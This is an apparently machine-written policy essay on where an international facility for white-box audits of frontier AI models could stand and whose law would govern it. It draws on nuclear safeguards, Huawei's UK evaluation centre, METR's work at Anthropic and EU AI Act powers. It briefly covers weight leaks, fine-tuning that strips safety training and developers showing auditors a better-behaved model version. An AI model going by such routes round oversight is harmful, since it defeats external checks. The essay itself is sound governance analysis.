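# Siting and Jurisdiction of an International AI Research Enclave

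## The facility and what its location decides

An international AI research enclave is a physically secured facility where researchers from several countries study the internals of a proprietary AI model but cannot take the model away. As of December 2026, no enclave holding a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) appears to exist. The idea combines two older practices, the outside audit and the guarded reading room. Proposals mostly concern physical security, computers and contracts, but the location matters too. An enclave could be in the model owner's building, on a government site, or in premises with the legal status of an international organization. The choice settles much about who controls access and whose courts deal with a theft.

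### Why outsiders want the internals

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer (the company that owns the model) sets by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Nearly everyone outside the company has only black-box access, which means they can type in a question and read the answer. White-box access also lets someone read and change the weights, see the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer) and compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.

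*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with the extra access. They can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it misbehave, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own. Researchers had already found that a small number of harmful examples could undo a language model's safety training almost entirely, so fine-tuning gives auditors some idea of what the model would do for someone who stole it.

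She can also examine the model's internal activations. Suppose she wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With only black-box access, she can check conversations for bias, but finding none proves little because there are vastly more possible conversations than she can try. If she has the activations, she can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't carry that information and so can't adjust its answers to match the user's politics.

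Some of these gains are better supported than others. Casper and colleagues concede that tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect, that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem, and that some black-box attacks on language models do about as well as white-box ones. The argument from fine-tuning looks stronger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that if evaluators miss a dangerous capability, the developer decides on a release without knowing about it.

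### Why developers guard them

Developers' greatest fear is that the weights will leak, as has happened before. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cited two cases in a 2024 Alignment Forum post. The French company Mistral had shared a 70-billion-weight model with a few other firms, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model slowly to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. Neither leak came from an audit, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge (Mistral's partners were building applications), but an auditor with a full copy could leak it in the same way.

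An auditor can also do damage without having a copy of the model file. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations may let a person reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to the next. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for a task force of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, lists model theft as one of seven security risks. Google, which has its own models to protect, helped fund the project.

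### The secured room

The enclave comes from two proposals from 2024. Casper and colleagues first considered a software interface that would let auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. They called this "de facto" white-box access and noted that nobody yet knew how to make such an interface both flexible and safe. Their physical alternative was a "secure research environment" at the developer's facilities, where auditors would get unrestricted white-box access.

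They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. It employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, so people of many nationalities already enter some of the most sensitive buildings in the world. But the agency's inspectors enter under agreements with states, whereas AI auditors have mostly entered with the developer's permission. Much of the inspectors' work also concerns nuclear material, which is hard to carry out unnoticed, while an AI auditor works near a file that anyone with the right cable could copy.

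Volkov and colleagues based their model on the secure rooms used by intelligence services and the nuclear and aerospace industries, called SCIFs in the United States. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door. Shielding blocks sound and radio signals, staff regularly search the room for hidden devices, and armed guards stand outside. The auditor works freely inside. A milder version replaces the room with a laptop that has no ports and does nothing except connect to the developer's research system.

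Both versions give the visitor only a screen and a keyboard, and that alone protects the weights rather well. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. A person copying it by hand at five bytes a second would need almost nine centuries. But a researcher can still leave with know-how, such as how the developer arranged the model's layers or filtered its training data. A search at the door can't detect what someone remembers, so a good part of the protection has to come from contracts and courts.

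The 2024 proposals contain little detail on that legal part. Casper and colleagues suggested borrowing confidentiality rules from financial auditing, but doubted whether developers could enforce protective measures on visitors as firmly as on employees without some outside legal structure. Volkov and colleagues left open how far researchers' productivity would fall, perhaps by a fifth and perhaps by a factor of ten. Casper and colleagues wanted the room at the developer's facilities, while Volkov and colleagues wanted it in AI hubs and universities, with computing hardware installed or connected. Neither proposal addressed which country's law would govern the room, a question that hardly arises when a domestic firm does the audit but does arise when the researchers come from abroad.

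### The parties and the sites

Besides the developer, an international enclave involves at least one state and usually several. The home state is the one whose law governs the developer as a company. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it is the United States. The host state is the one where the enclave is located, and it may also be the home state. An international body sends the researchers or runs the facility. It might be a treaty organization, a network of national institutes or a private foundation. A visiting researcher's country of nationality may also have a claim on her conduct.

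On the developer's premises, the weights can stay on machines that the company already runs. The company issues the badges, supplies the computers and admits researchers under a contract that requires confidentiality. Ordinary local law applies in the building. This is usually the law of the developer's home state, but a developer with an office in London or Zurich could open the room there, which would make the UK or Switzerland the host state.

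A host government's site could be a national laboratory, a secure ministry building or the offices of a state AI institute. The developer must either send the model's weights there or connect the room to its own servers. Public employees guard the entrance, and the state's rules on clearance and official secrets determine who may enter. If the host is not the home state, the model, or at least access to it, crosses a border.

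Premises get international status from a host agreement, which is a treaty or contract in which the host state and an international body set the status of the body's buildings, staff and property. Under such an agreement, the international body controls entry, and even the host's officials need its permission to enter. The developer is either a guest or a supplier there.

### Jurisdiction, inviolability and immunity

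Jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people and events, rests mainly on territory and nationality. A state's law covers whatever happens on its soil, whoever does it, and the state may also make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they act. These grounds often overlap. If a French researcher copies a file in an enclave in Switzerland, Swiss law applies because of the place, and French law may apply because of her nationality. The American developer that showed her the file is still subject to American law for doing so.

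Making a rule and enforcing it are separate powers, though. No state may send its police into another state's territory without that state's consent. A state therefore enforces rules based on nationality mainly through what it can reach at home, such as a company's head office and bank accounts.

International bodies often have two protections that are easily confused. Inviolability bars the host's authorities from entering premises, or from searching or seizing protected papers, without consent. Immunity blocks court proceedings. Suppose a drive with copied weights lies in a desk inside an international body's building. The police may not enter to retrieve it unless the body agrees, and the developer cannot sue the body in local courts over the loss. Copying the weights may still have been a crime, and the case can go ahead if the body waives its immunity.

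Under either protection, the building remains the host's territory. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the host's officers from entering an embassy without the head of mission's consent, but it also requires diplomats to respect the host's laws. Similarly, a 1947 agreement keeps American officers out of the United Nations headquarters in New York unless the Secretary-General consents, but federal, state and local law still apply inside except where the agreement provides otherwise. Special status for an enclave would mostly change who may enforce the host's law inside the building and, to a lesser degree, which laws apply there.

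Four questions about an enclave therefore depend, to different degrees, on where it stands:

- Who may enter? Whoever runs the building decides on the badge, but the host state decides on the visa, and a researcher needs both.
- Who may search? In an ordinary building the police can come with a warrant. In inviolable premises they need an invitation.
- Whose courts hear a case? Normally the host's, because the act took place there, but other states' courts may claim it too, and an immunity may stop it.
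- Who can cut off access? The operator can lock the room and the host can refuse visas. The developer can simply stop supplying models, and its home state can press it to do so, wherever the room is.

### What exists in December 2026

Of the items on that list, only cutting off access has been tested recently, though the test did not involve an enclave. Foreign governments and outside evaluators currently get access to frontier models through voluntary arrangements with each developer.

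Hurel and colleagues describe these arrangements using three access levels from Charnock and colleagues. At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access and basic documentation. AL2 is grey-box access, which gives the evaluator some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, along with limited fine-tuning and fuller documentation. AL3 is full white-box access, with comprehensive information on how the developer built and tested the model. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for granting any of these levels, and called access decisions ad hoc. Their study leaves out access by government regulators and does not consider an international facility.

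As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, the lowest level on the scale, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading a model's written reasoning, but grey-box and white-box access remained highly limited. Evaluators also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025.

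Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, probably comes closest to what an enclave would offer. According to Hurel and colleagues, it assessed 30 models in its first two years. The institute has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. That is much more than a customer gets, but it is not the same as holding the weights. Developers take part voluntarily, and in August 2026 the responsible minister declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

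Its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have lately been reporting informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about the center's independence. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

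Agreements between governments mostly concern methods and findings. The British and American institutes, however, once agreed to share access to models (AI Safety Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). The AI Security Institute's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart covers evaluation practice and research results. Britain also plans to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

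The British institute lost part of its access in September 2026 without any change in the law. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. This had never happened before with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although US export controls had briefly barred foreign users from two earlier models in June. The week before the Mythos 5.1 launch, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

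Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It is not certain whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. The company said at the time that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

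The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Nothing about the institute's building, staff or legal powers had changed in those weeks. An enclave on British soil would have been just as exposed, unless it already held a copy of the weights. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that testing would continue. But when a reporter asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

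## A facility on the developer's premises

An enclave in the developer's building leaves the model where it is. The company sets aside a room, connects it to the servers that hold the weights, and lets the researchers in. This site needs the least construction and almost no new law. It also gives the company the most control over how outsiders study its model.

### How the arrangement works

The developer owns the building, the network and the computers, so it makes most of the decisions before the researchers arrive. Its engineers choose which version of the model to load, and they install the tools for reading activations or fine-tuning. Its lawyers draw up a contract with the researchers or with the international body that sends them. It would normally cover who may come, what they may do with the model, what they must keep secret, who reads their findings before publication, and which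 country's courts hear a dispute.

A researcher shows a company badge, leaves her phone in a locker and works at a company terminal while the company's systems log her commands. To take a chart home, she submits it to company staff, who check that it reveals nothing the company wants to keep secret. They later check her paper in the same way.

Since ordinary local law applies, the company can call the police if a researcher copies a file. The police can search the room and arrest her, and the company can sue her under the contract. Local law also applies to the company, so a court could order it to hand over the enclave's logs.

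The main advantage of a facility on the developer's premises is that the model's weights never move, so nobody has to protect a second copy or a shipment. The company's existing security team covers the room, and the company already has the racks of specialised chips that a frontier model needs.

The drawback is that the company being studied runs the laboratory. It could load a better-behaved version of the model than the one it sells. It can see from the logs what the researchers are looking for, withhold results as confidential, and decline to renew the contract. An engineer might also load last month's version by mistake, and a foreign government reading the findings would struggle to rule out either deception or error.

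### Laboratories inside nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a version of this problem since 1969. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the uranium and plutonium. Inspectors have to take small samples of the material and measure them, because it flows through pipes and tanks and can't be counted.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's first inspections of a nuclear reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York state. The inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff and copied down readings from the operator's instruments. The plant's commercial customers were more demanding, and their agents began sending samples to independent laboratories. The agency later did the same.

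At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, the agency learned that the operator was filtering its samples before analysing them, so the plutonium in undissolved bits of fuel went unmeasured. Ehinger and Johnson treat this as a measurement problem and don't suggest that anyone was cheating. Still, an inspector who relied on the operator's results would have had the wrong figure for plutonium.

Inspectorates eventually put their own laboratories inside the plants. The French company Orano runs the reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy, but the European Commission's energy directorate owns the laboratory there. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, operates the laboratory with staff from Karlsruhe. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, take samples at set points in the process and pass them to the laboratory.

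The laboratory at La Hague is a small operation. Two to three analysts travel there each week, and it runs for about 45 weeks a year, according to the Joint Research Centre. In more than two decades it has analysed some 15,000 samples, or roughly fifteen per working week. The Covid-19 pandemic closed it for only a few extra weeks.

Analysts work on site mostly for practical reasons, such as faster results, less waste and less transport of radioactive material. They can also be surer that a sample came from the tank on the label, because a sample that never leaves the site passes through fewer hands. When their result differs from the operator's declaration, they measure again with a slower method whose uncertainty is around 0.1%.

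There was a sister laboratory at Sellafield in north-west England. The Commission's institute in Karlsruhe designed and built it with the plant's operator, BNFL, and it cost £5.1 million, NEI Magazine reported when it opened. The institute's technicians staffed it, and BNFL barely handled the samples. But Euratom, BNFL and the institute had different working practices, which they had to examine carefully to get the safety authorities' agreement.

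Britain then left Euratom. Euratom's inspections there ended at the end of 2020, and the withdrawal agreement transferred ownership of its safeguards equipment in the country to Britain. The laboratory was on British soil, inside a British company's plant, and the Commission had the right to work in it only while the treaty applied to Britain.

At Rokkasho in northern Japan, the International Atomic Energy Agency shares its laboratory with the state's inspectorate, the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), and each analyses the samples independently. The plant's operator owns the automatic system that draws liquid from the tanks, so the two inspectorates have less control over how the samples reach them than over the analysis. The agency therefore added a tracking system that checks the vials for tampering, follows them from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back, and confirms that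 the liquid came from the right tank.

This sort of checking was expensive. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Most of the systems originally had few if any features for authenticating their data, and adding them later raised the cost considerably. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that the operator, the state and the agency each have independent instruments wherever possible. They think it might have been cheaper for the agency to own and control the equipment from the start, though lack of space in a plant will always force some sharing.

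For an AI enclave, the same advice would mean that the researchers bring their own workstations and analysis software, and the company supplies only the model. Developers would hate this because they fear having unfamiliar equipment near the weights. Rokkasho's experience offers a partial answer. Ehinger and Johnson want third parties to test every system for vulnerabilities, and they want the inspectors' data system kept physically separate from the plant's controls. But the researchers' machines would need some connection to the model, so they couldn't be fully separate from the developer's systems.

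Ehinger and Johnson also warn against letting the operator see the inspectors' data before it makes its declaration, because the data could influence what it declares. In an enclave, the developer's logs would create the same problem, since the developer could watch the researchers' results come in and adjust its safety claims before publishing them. A simple remedy would be for the developer to file its claims before it can see any results.

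### Sensitive papers under joint seal

Inspectors also need drawings that show where the pipes run. Some of these contain trade secrets, and some would help a country that wanted to build a bomb. Ehinger and Johnson report that at Rokkasho such drawings must stay at the plant, in a controlled area under the seals of both the agency and the state. A seal can't stop a determined person from getting in, but it shows that somebody did. With two seals, neither side can open the store without the other finding out.

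INFCIRC/153, the agency's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, contains the same idea. Under paragraph 8, a state can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The state doesn't have to send the information to the agency, but it must keep it available for further examination. The paragraph also limits the agency to the minimum information it needs.

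This comes close to an enclave in treaty form, because the visitors may read the material and return to it but not take it away. The seal is harder to copy, since a company uses its weights all day and can't lock them away between visits. It could instead let the researchers record a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the weights file that changes if any of the weights do. The researchers could compute the hash again at the next visit to check whether the model was the same. They would still need assurance that the company's computer was hashing the right file, and attestation (evidence from a chip of which software it is running) may help with that.

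The nuclear comparison has two larger weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors mainly want to know how much plutonium there is, and they can learn that without understanding most of the operator's trade secrets, whereas a white-box researcher studies the model, which is itself the secret. Inspectors can also detect missing plutonium by comparing what went into the plant with what came out, but this kind of accounting wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original would be unchanged.

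### What stands behind the inspectors

The analysts at La Hague don't depend on Orano's goodwill, because Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. That duty covers all civil nuclear material in every member state, including those with nuclear weapons (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger et al., 2010, *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague*).

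Article 81 gives the inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If an operator turns them away, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. Under Article 83, the Commission can impose penalties for breaking the rules, ranging from a warning to putting the company under outside administration for up to four months or withdrawing its nuclear materials.

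The treaty gives inspectors rights inside the building, which otherwise remains subject to host law like any other in the country. Even at the research sites it owns in Italy, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, Euratom must follow the host country's safety and environmental rules, as its *Report on the implementation of the obligations under the Joint Convention* explains.

In Japan, the inspectors' authority comes from the country's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they have used it to get a plant modified. During testing at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, air collected under metal sheaths in the tank where dissolved fuel is first measured precisely, causing false pressure readings. The agency asked for a change, and the operator cut the sheaths away, which was expensive and took a long time.

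Treaties don't settle everything, though. Ehinger and Johnson found that other design changes at Rokkasho were very difficult because of the operator's contracts with its suppliers, and that the agency hadn't worked out its own requirements early enough. At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, information about the process remained hard to get because so much of it counted as proprietary. Developers would probably raise the same objection more often under an AI treaty, since nearly everything in a white-box study is proprietary.

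A visitor under contract is in a much weaker position. She can claim only what the company agreed to, and if it turns her away, she can sue, but may well win damages rather than access. Once the contract expires, she has no basis to sue. No government backs her unless it chooses to treat her case as a diplomatic matter. The launch of Mythos 5.1 left Britain's AI Security Institute in much the same position.

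### Huawei's evaluation centre

A case from telecoms is closer to AI because it involved studying software. In November 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei wanted to sell equipment to Britain's phone networks, and the government wanted someone to check it for security flaws first.

Huawei owned the centre (HCSEC) and employed its staff, but the state had a large say in how they worked. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the arrangement. The centre had 39 employees. All permanent staff needed the level of security clearance required in the intelligence services, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sponsored their applications. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, typically for six months. The NCSC also approved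 the programme of work, and its head chaired the oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy.

Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 the board was satisfied that it could, but Huawei still had some influence as its owner. Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over money, hiring and purchasing expired in December, and the company took some time to issue a new one. A contractual matter had also limited, in practice, the government's freedom to decide which products the centre examined. The board found that the late deliveries had done no harm, and that may be right, but a developer that wanted to slow down an enclave could use similar routine delays to do so.

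The centre nevertheless produced findings that hurt its owner. The 2021 report refers to "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. Two years earlier, the board had said it could give "only limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable, although it did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference, according to Li and Soo in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws rules out Chinese state*. So company employees in a company building can criticise their employer, at least when a government vets them and oversees their work. Huawei's need for British customers surely helped. An enclave with no comparable leverage over the developer might not do as well.

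The hardest problem was to show that the code the centre examined was the code Huawei's equipment ran. The centre read source code, which programmers write and a compiler turns into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs on the equipment. In 2019 the board could not verify that the binaries in the equipment Huawei was supplying came from that source code, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explained. In principle, Huawei could have submitted a clean version for review and installed another. The same hardware could also run different software builds in different parts of a network.

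The solution was to rebuild the binary from the source code held at the centre and compare it with the one in the networks. The National Cyber Security Centre wanted this to become routine for all products in Britain, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Huawei met the standard for eight product builds in 2020, ten years after its centre opened. It promised that, from that December, all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain would meet it too.

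A model is in one respect easier to check than compiled software, because researchers can compare two weights files directly. But customers reach the model through servers that the researchers never see, and its behaviour also depends on instructions, filters and other software around it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has warned that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software that turns it into an agent (reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Researchers in an enclave could therefore study the same weights that customers use and still be misled about how the product behaves.

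Banbury also shows that a third country can interfere. The centre was part of Huawei's British company, which the United States put on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. The centre's productivity suffered, and in November 2020 Huawei and the National Cyber Security Centre moved it into a separate company that was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this the only option for keeping the centre going. By then, the British government had advised networks to stop buying certain Huawei products, partly because it was concerned that new American rules would leave the centre unable to vouch for them.

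### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The nearest thing to an on-site enclave in AI so far is the arrangement between Anthropic and METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

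The terms resemble those of an enclave in the developer's building. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees had desks in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and about the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could not veto their findings. It could require redactions only within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decided whether a given passage fell into them.

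In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it discloses at the top of the report that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

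Anthropic said the cuts were meant to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Three weeks earlier, it had explained its broader reasoning in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution was to show such material to evaluators and have them publish their reasoned conclusions.

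This argument is serious because anything METR publishes reaches Anthropic's competitors the same day, and details of what speeds up AI research might accelerate a race that many safety researchers want to slow down. But the company could use the same argument to withhold embarrassing facts as easily as dangerous ones, and readers can't tell which they are missing. They have to trust METR to object if the company abuses its power, even though METR needs the company's permission to come back.

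METR did have some protection. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read this as a sign that METR had a stronger case than it was free to publish. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

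The company also let criticism through. In its public August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less sure and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR had read both versions, which nobody outside the building could have compared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

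The formal terms are a poor guide to how much a company will redact. Anthropic could veto the whole text of a review published in October and redact any part of it, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing. However, they had seen only the company's internal risk report. In a pilot that spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also held back nothing that mattered to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), apart from exceptions marked in the text. The heavy redactions came in November, when the evaluators had seen the most. White-box research on the weights would probably lead to more of them, since a good result may reveal how the model works.

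METR's visit involved an American organization studying an American company, so it was not an international enclave. METR mostly looked at records and data about the pace of research. We can learn a good deal from the visit about control over publication, but much less about protecting weights from visitors.

The redactions would matter even more for an international enclave. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which it could do because the company and its records are under US jurisdiction. Another country's parliament could only request the report, even if that country's researchers had worked in the enclave.

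Anthropic seems to accept that private contracts are not enough. According to EconoTimes, it aims to finish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on what governments could do for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal would cover who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

### What the EU can demand under Article 92

The European Commission already has a legal claim to access that doesn't depend on a developer's consent. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has requested from the company are not enough to judge whether the company is following the law. It may also do so to investigate risks at EU level from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

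The Commission can request access to the model through an API (the interface that lets other software send it questions) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Its request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine for refusing. Since August 2026, that fine has been up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

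This resembles the Euratom inspectors' position more than METR's. A developer can't let the arrangement lapse, and an American company is covered if it offers its model in the EU. The Article also lets the Commission send experts even if it has none on its own staff.

But Article 92 may not cover an enclave. Its text doesn't mention weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include white-box work on the developer's machines, and a developer could reply that an API and the source code are enough. The article also doesn't give anyone the right to enter a building. EU lawmakers have granted such a power elsewhere, in the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest online platforms.

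Even with an explicit right of entry, EU officials would need American consent to enter an office in San Francisco. The Commission's leverage comes from fines and from access to the European market. A developer that valued its weights more than its European customers could refuse the inspection and keep its model out of the EU.

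## A facility on a host government's site

A government that can't send its researchers into a developer's office in San Francisco can offer the developer a building on a government site. The government supplies the rooms, the guards and perhaps the computers, and the developer brings the model or a connection to it. OpenAI has already taken a model's weights to an American weapons laboratory. States and companies also keep rockets, uranium centrifuges and government databases on foreign soil, and the treaties governing these arrangements show how much control a host will give up.

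### How the weights reached Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* described a plan to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, would share the machine with its sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier in the year.

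According to Keating's (2026) Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI representatives arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the model weights in locked metal briefcases. They had to bring the weights by hand because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. The laboratory's announcement does not describe how the weights got there.

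Scientists at Los Alamos queried o3 from their desktops, much as anyone uses ChatGPT, so the site isn't an enclave. OpenAI had also released the model to the public a few weeks before the weights arrived in briefcases. The case shows that a developer will give its weights to a government it trusts, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer would let outsiders study them there.

An enclave on a state site could start in the same way. The developer encrypts the weights, couriers bring the drives, and engineers load the model and supply the key. From then on, the weights sit in the memory of computers that the host's staff run, and an administrator with enough privileges could copy them. A hardware enclave (a protected area inside a chip, designed so that even the machine's administrator can't read it) would make this harder. But researchers with physical access to the hardware have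 broken several such designs, and the host would have that access all the time.

The developer could instead keep the weights on its own servers at home and connect the host government's building to them. The host would then control entry to the building but never hold the model, and the developer could end access within hours. Britain lost early access to Mythos 5.1, so it might well prefer to hold a copy of the weights.

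### What the state can do in its own building

Host governments usually want visitors to a secure site to hold a security clearance. States rarely grant one to a foreigner without an agreement with that person's government. Britain and the United States have had an agreement on handling each other's classified information since 1961, but an enclave with researchers from twenty countries would need many more agreements or less strict entry requirements.

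If the host treats the work as an official secret, a researcher who discloses it may be committing a crime and not just breaching a contract. That should deter leaks better than the threat of a lawsuit. Secrecy also lets the host suppress findings, and a government that uses the model in its own armed forces might want to hide a weakness in it.

The host's police and intelligence services can enter without anyone's consent because the state owns the building. The developer can ask for a contract that bars the intelligence services from accessing the machines, but it would struggle to detect a violation.

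How much this matters depends on whether the host state is also the AI developer's home state. At Los Alamos it was, so OpenAI's weights stayed in the country and the company was already subject to the host government's laws. The difficulty on such a site is with foreign researchers, who need the home state's permission to enter the country, enter the building and access the technology.

If the enclave is in a third state, two governments have some control over the weights. The home state can attach conditions to the export, while the host controls the building. A host with no frontier developer of its own has more to gain from secretly copying the weights than the United States does. But it may admit researchers whom the United States would turn away, which could be a good reason to build there. The home state would then want a say in how the host runs the site, as it already has with rockets.

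### Segregated areas at British spaceports

Much of the technology that puts a satellite into orbit could also deliver a warhead, so the United States rarely lets a rocket leave the country without conditions. Britain wanted American companies to launch from its new spaceports, and in June 2020 the two governments agreed on terms, which the UK government's *Technology Safeguards associated with United States Participation in Space Launches* (2020) sets out in full.

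The treaty divides the launch site into zones. People may enter a Controlled Area if Britain, the United States or another government involved in the launch has authorised them. A Segregated Area is usually a much smaller zone within a Controlled Area. The two governments mark it out together, and Britain must make sure that only people authorised by the United States get in. According to UK government guidance, a Segregated Area exists only while American technology is on the site for a launch.

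The main clauses work as follows:

- American staff control the door of the Segregated Area around the clock, and only the US government or a company with a US export licence can issue badges. If Britain has concerns about someone on the American list, the two governments consult. The treaty gives Britain no veto.
- US officials at the spaceport may inspect American equipment at any time. The treaty records that they intend to give notice, but doesn't oblige them to.
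- British officials receive a packing list for each sealed container. They may not open the container except under procedures that both governments have agreed.
- If a launch fails, American staff may join the search for wreckage, and normally only they may take it apart. British authorities need an American observer to photograph it, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise.
- If the United States revokes an export licence, Britain must not interfere with the return of the equipment and must help if necessary.

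Britain gave up control over access to the Segregated Areas, but its law still applies there. Under Article VI, British authorities have access to these areas, and even to the technical data, when their duties require it, although they must follow agreed procedures. American staff go through ordinary passport and customs control, and nothing in the treaty gives them immunity or makes the areas inviolable.

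Britain also accepted limits outside the zone. Without US agreement, it cannot allow significant equipment, technology, staff or money from countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group, into essential parts of its launch facilities. China is not a member, so a similar clause for AI might bar the host from taking Chinese money or admitting Chinese researchers, which would be a problem for an enclave meant to be international.

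The treaty binds only the two governments, so it gives a company no direct protection. The governments settle disputes through diplomatic channels, with no court or arbitrator, and either can leave with a year's notice. The duties to protect information and return equipment after a failed launch continue after a government leaves. An AI developer with a complaint against the host would first have to persuade its own government to take it up.

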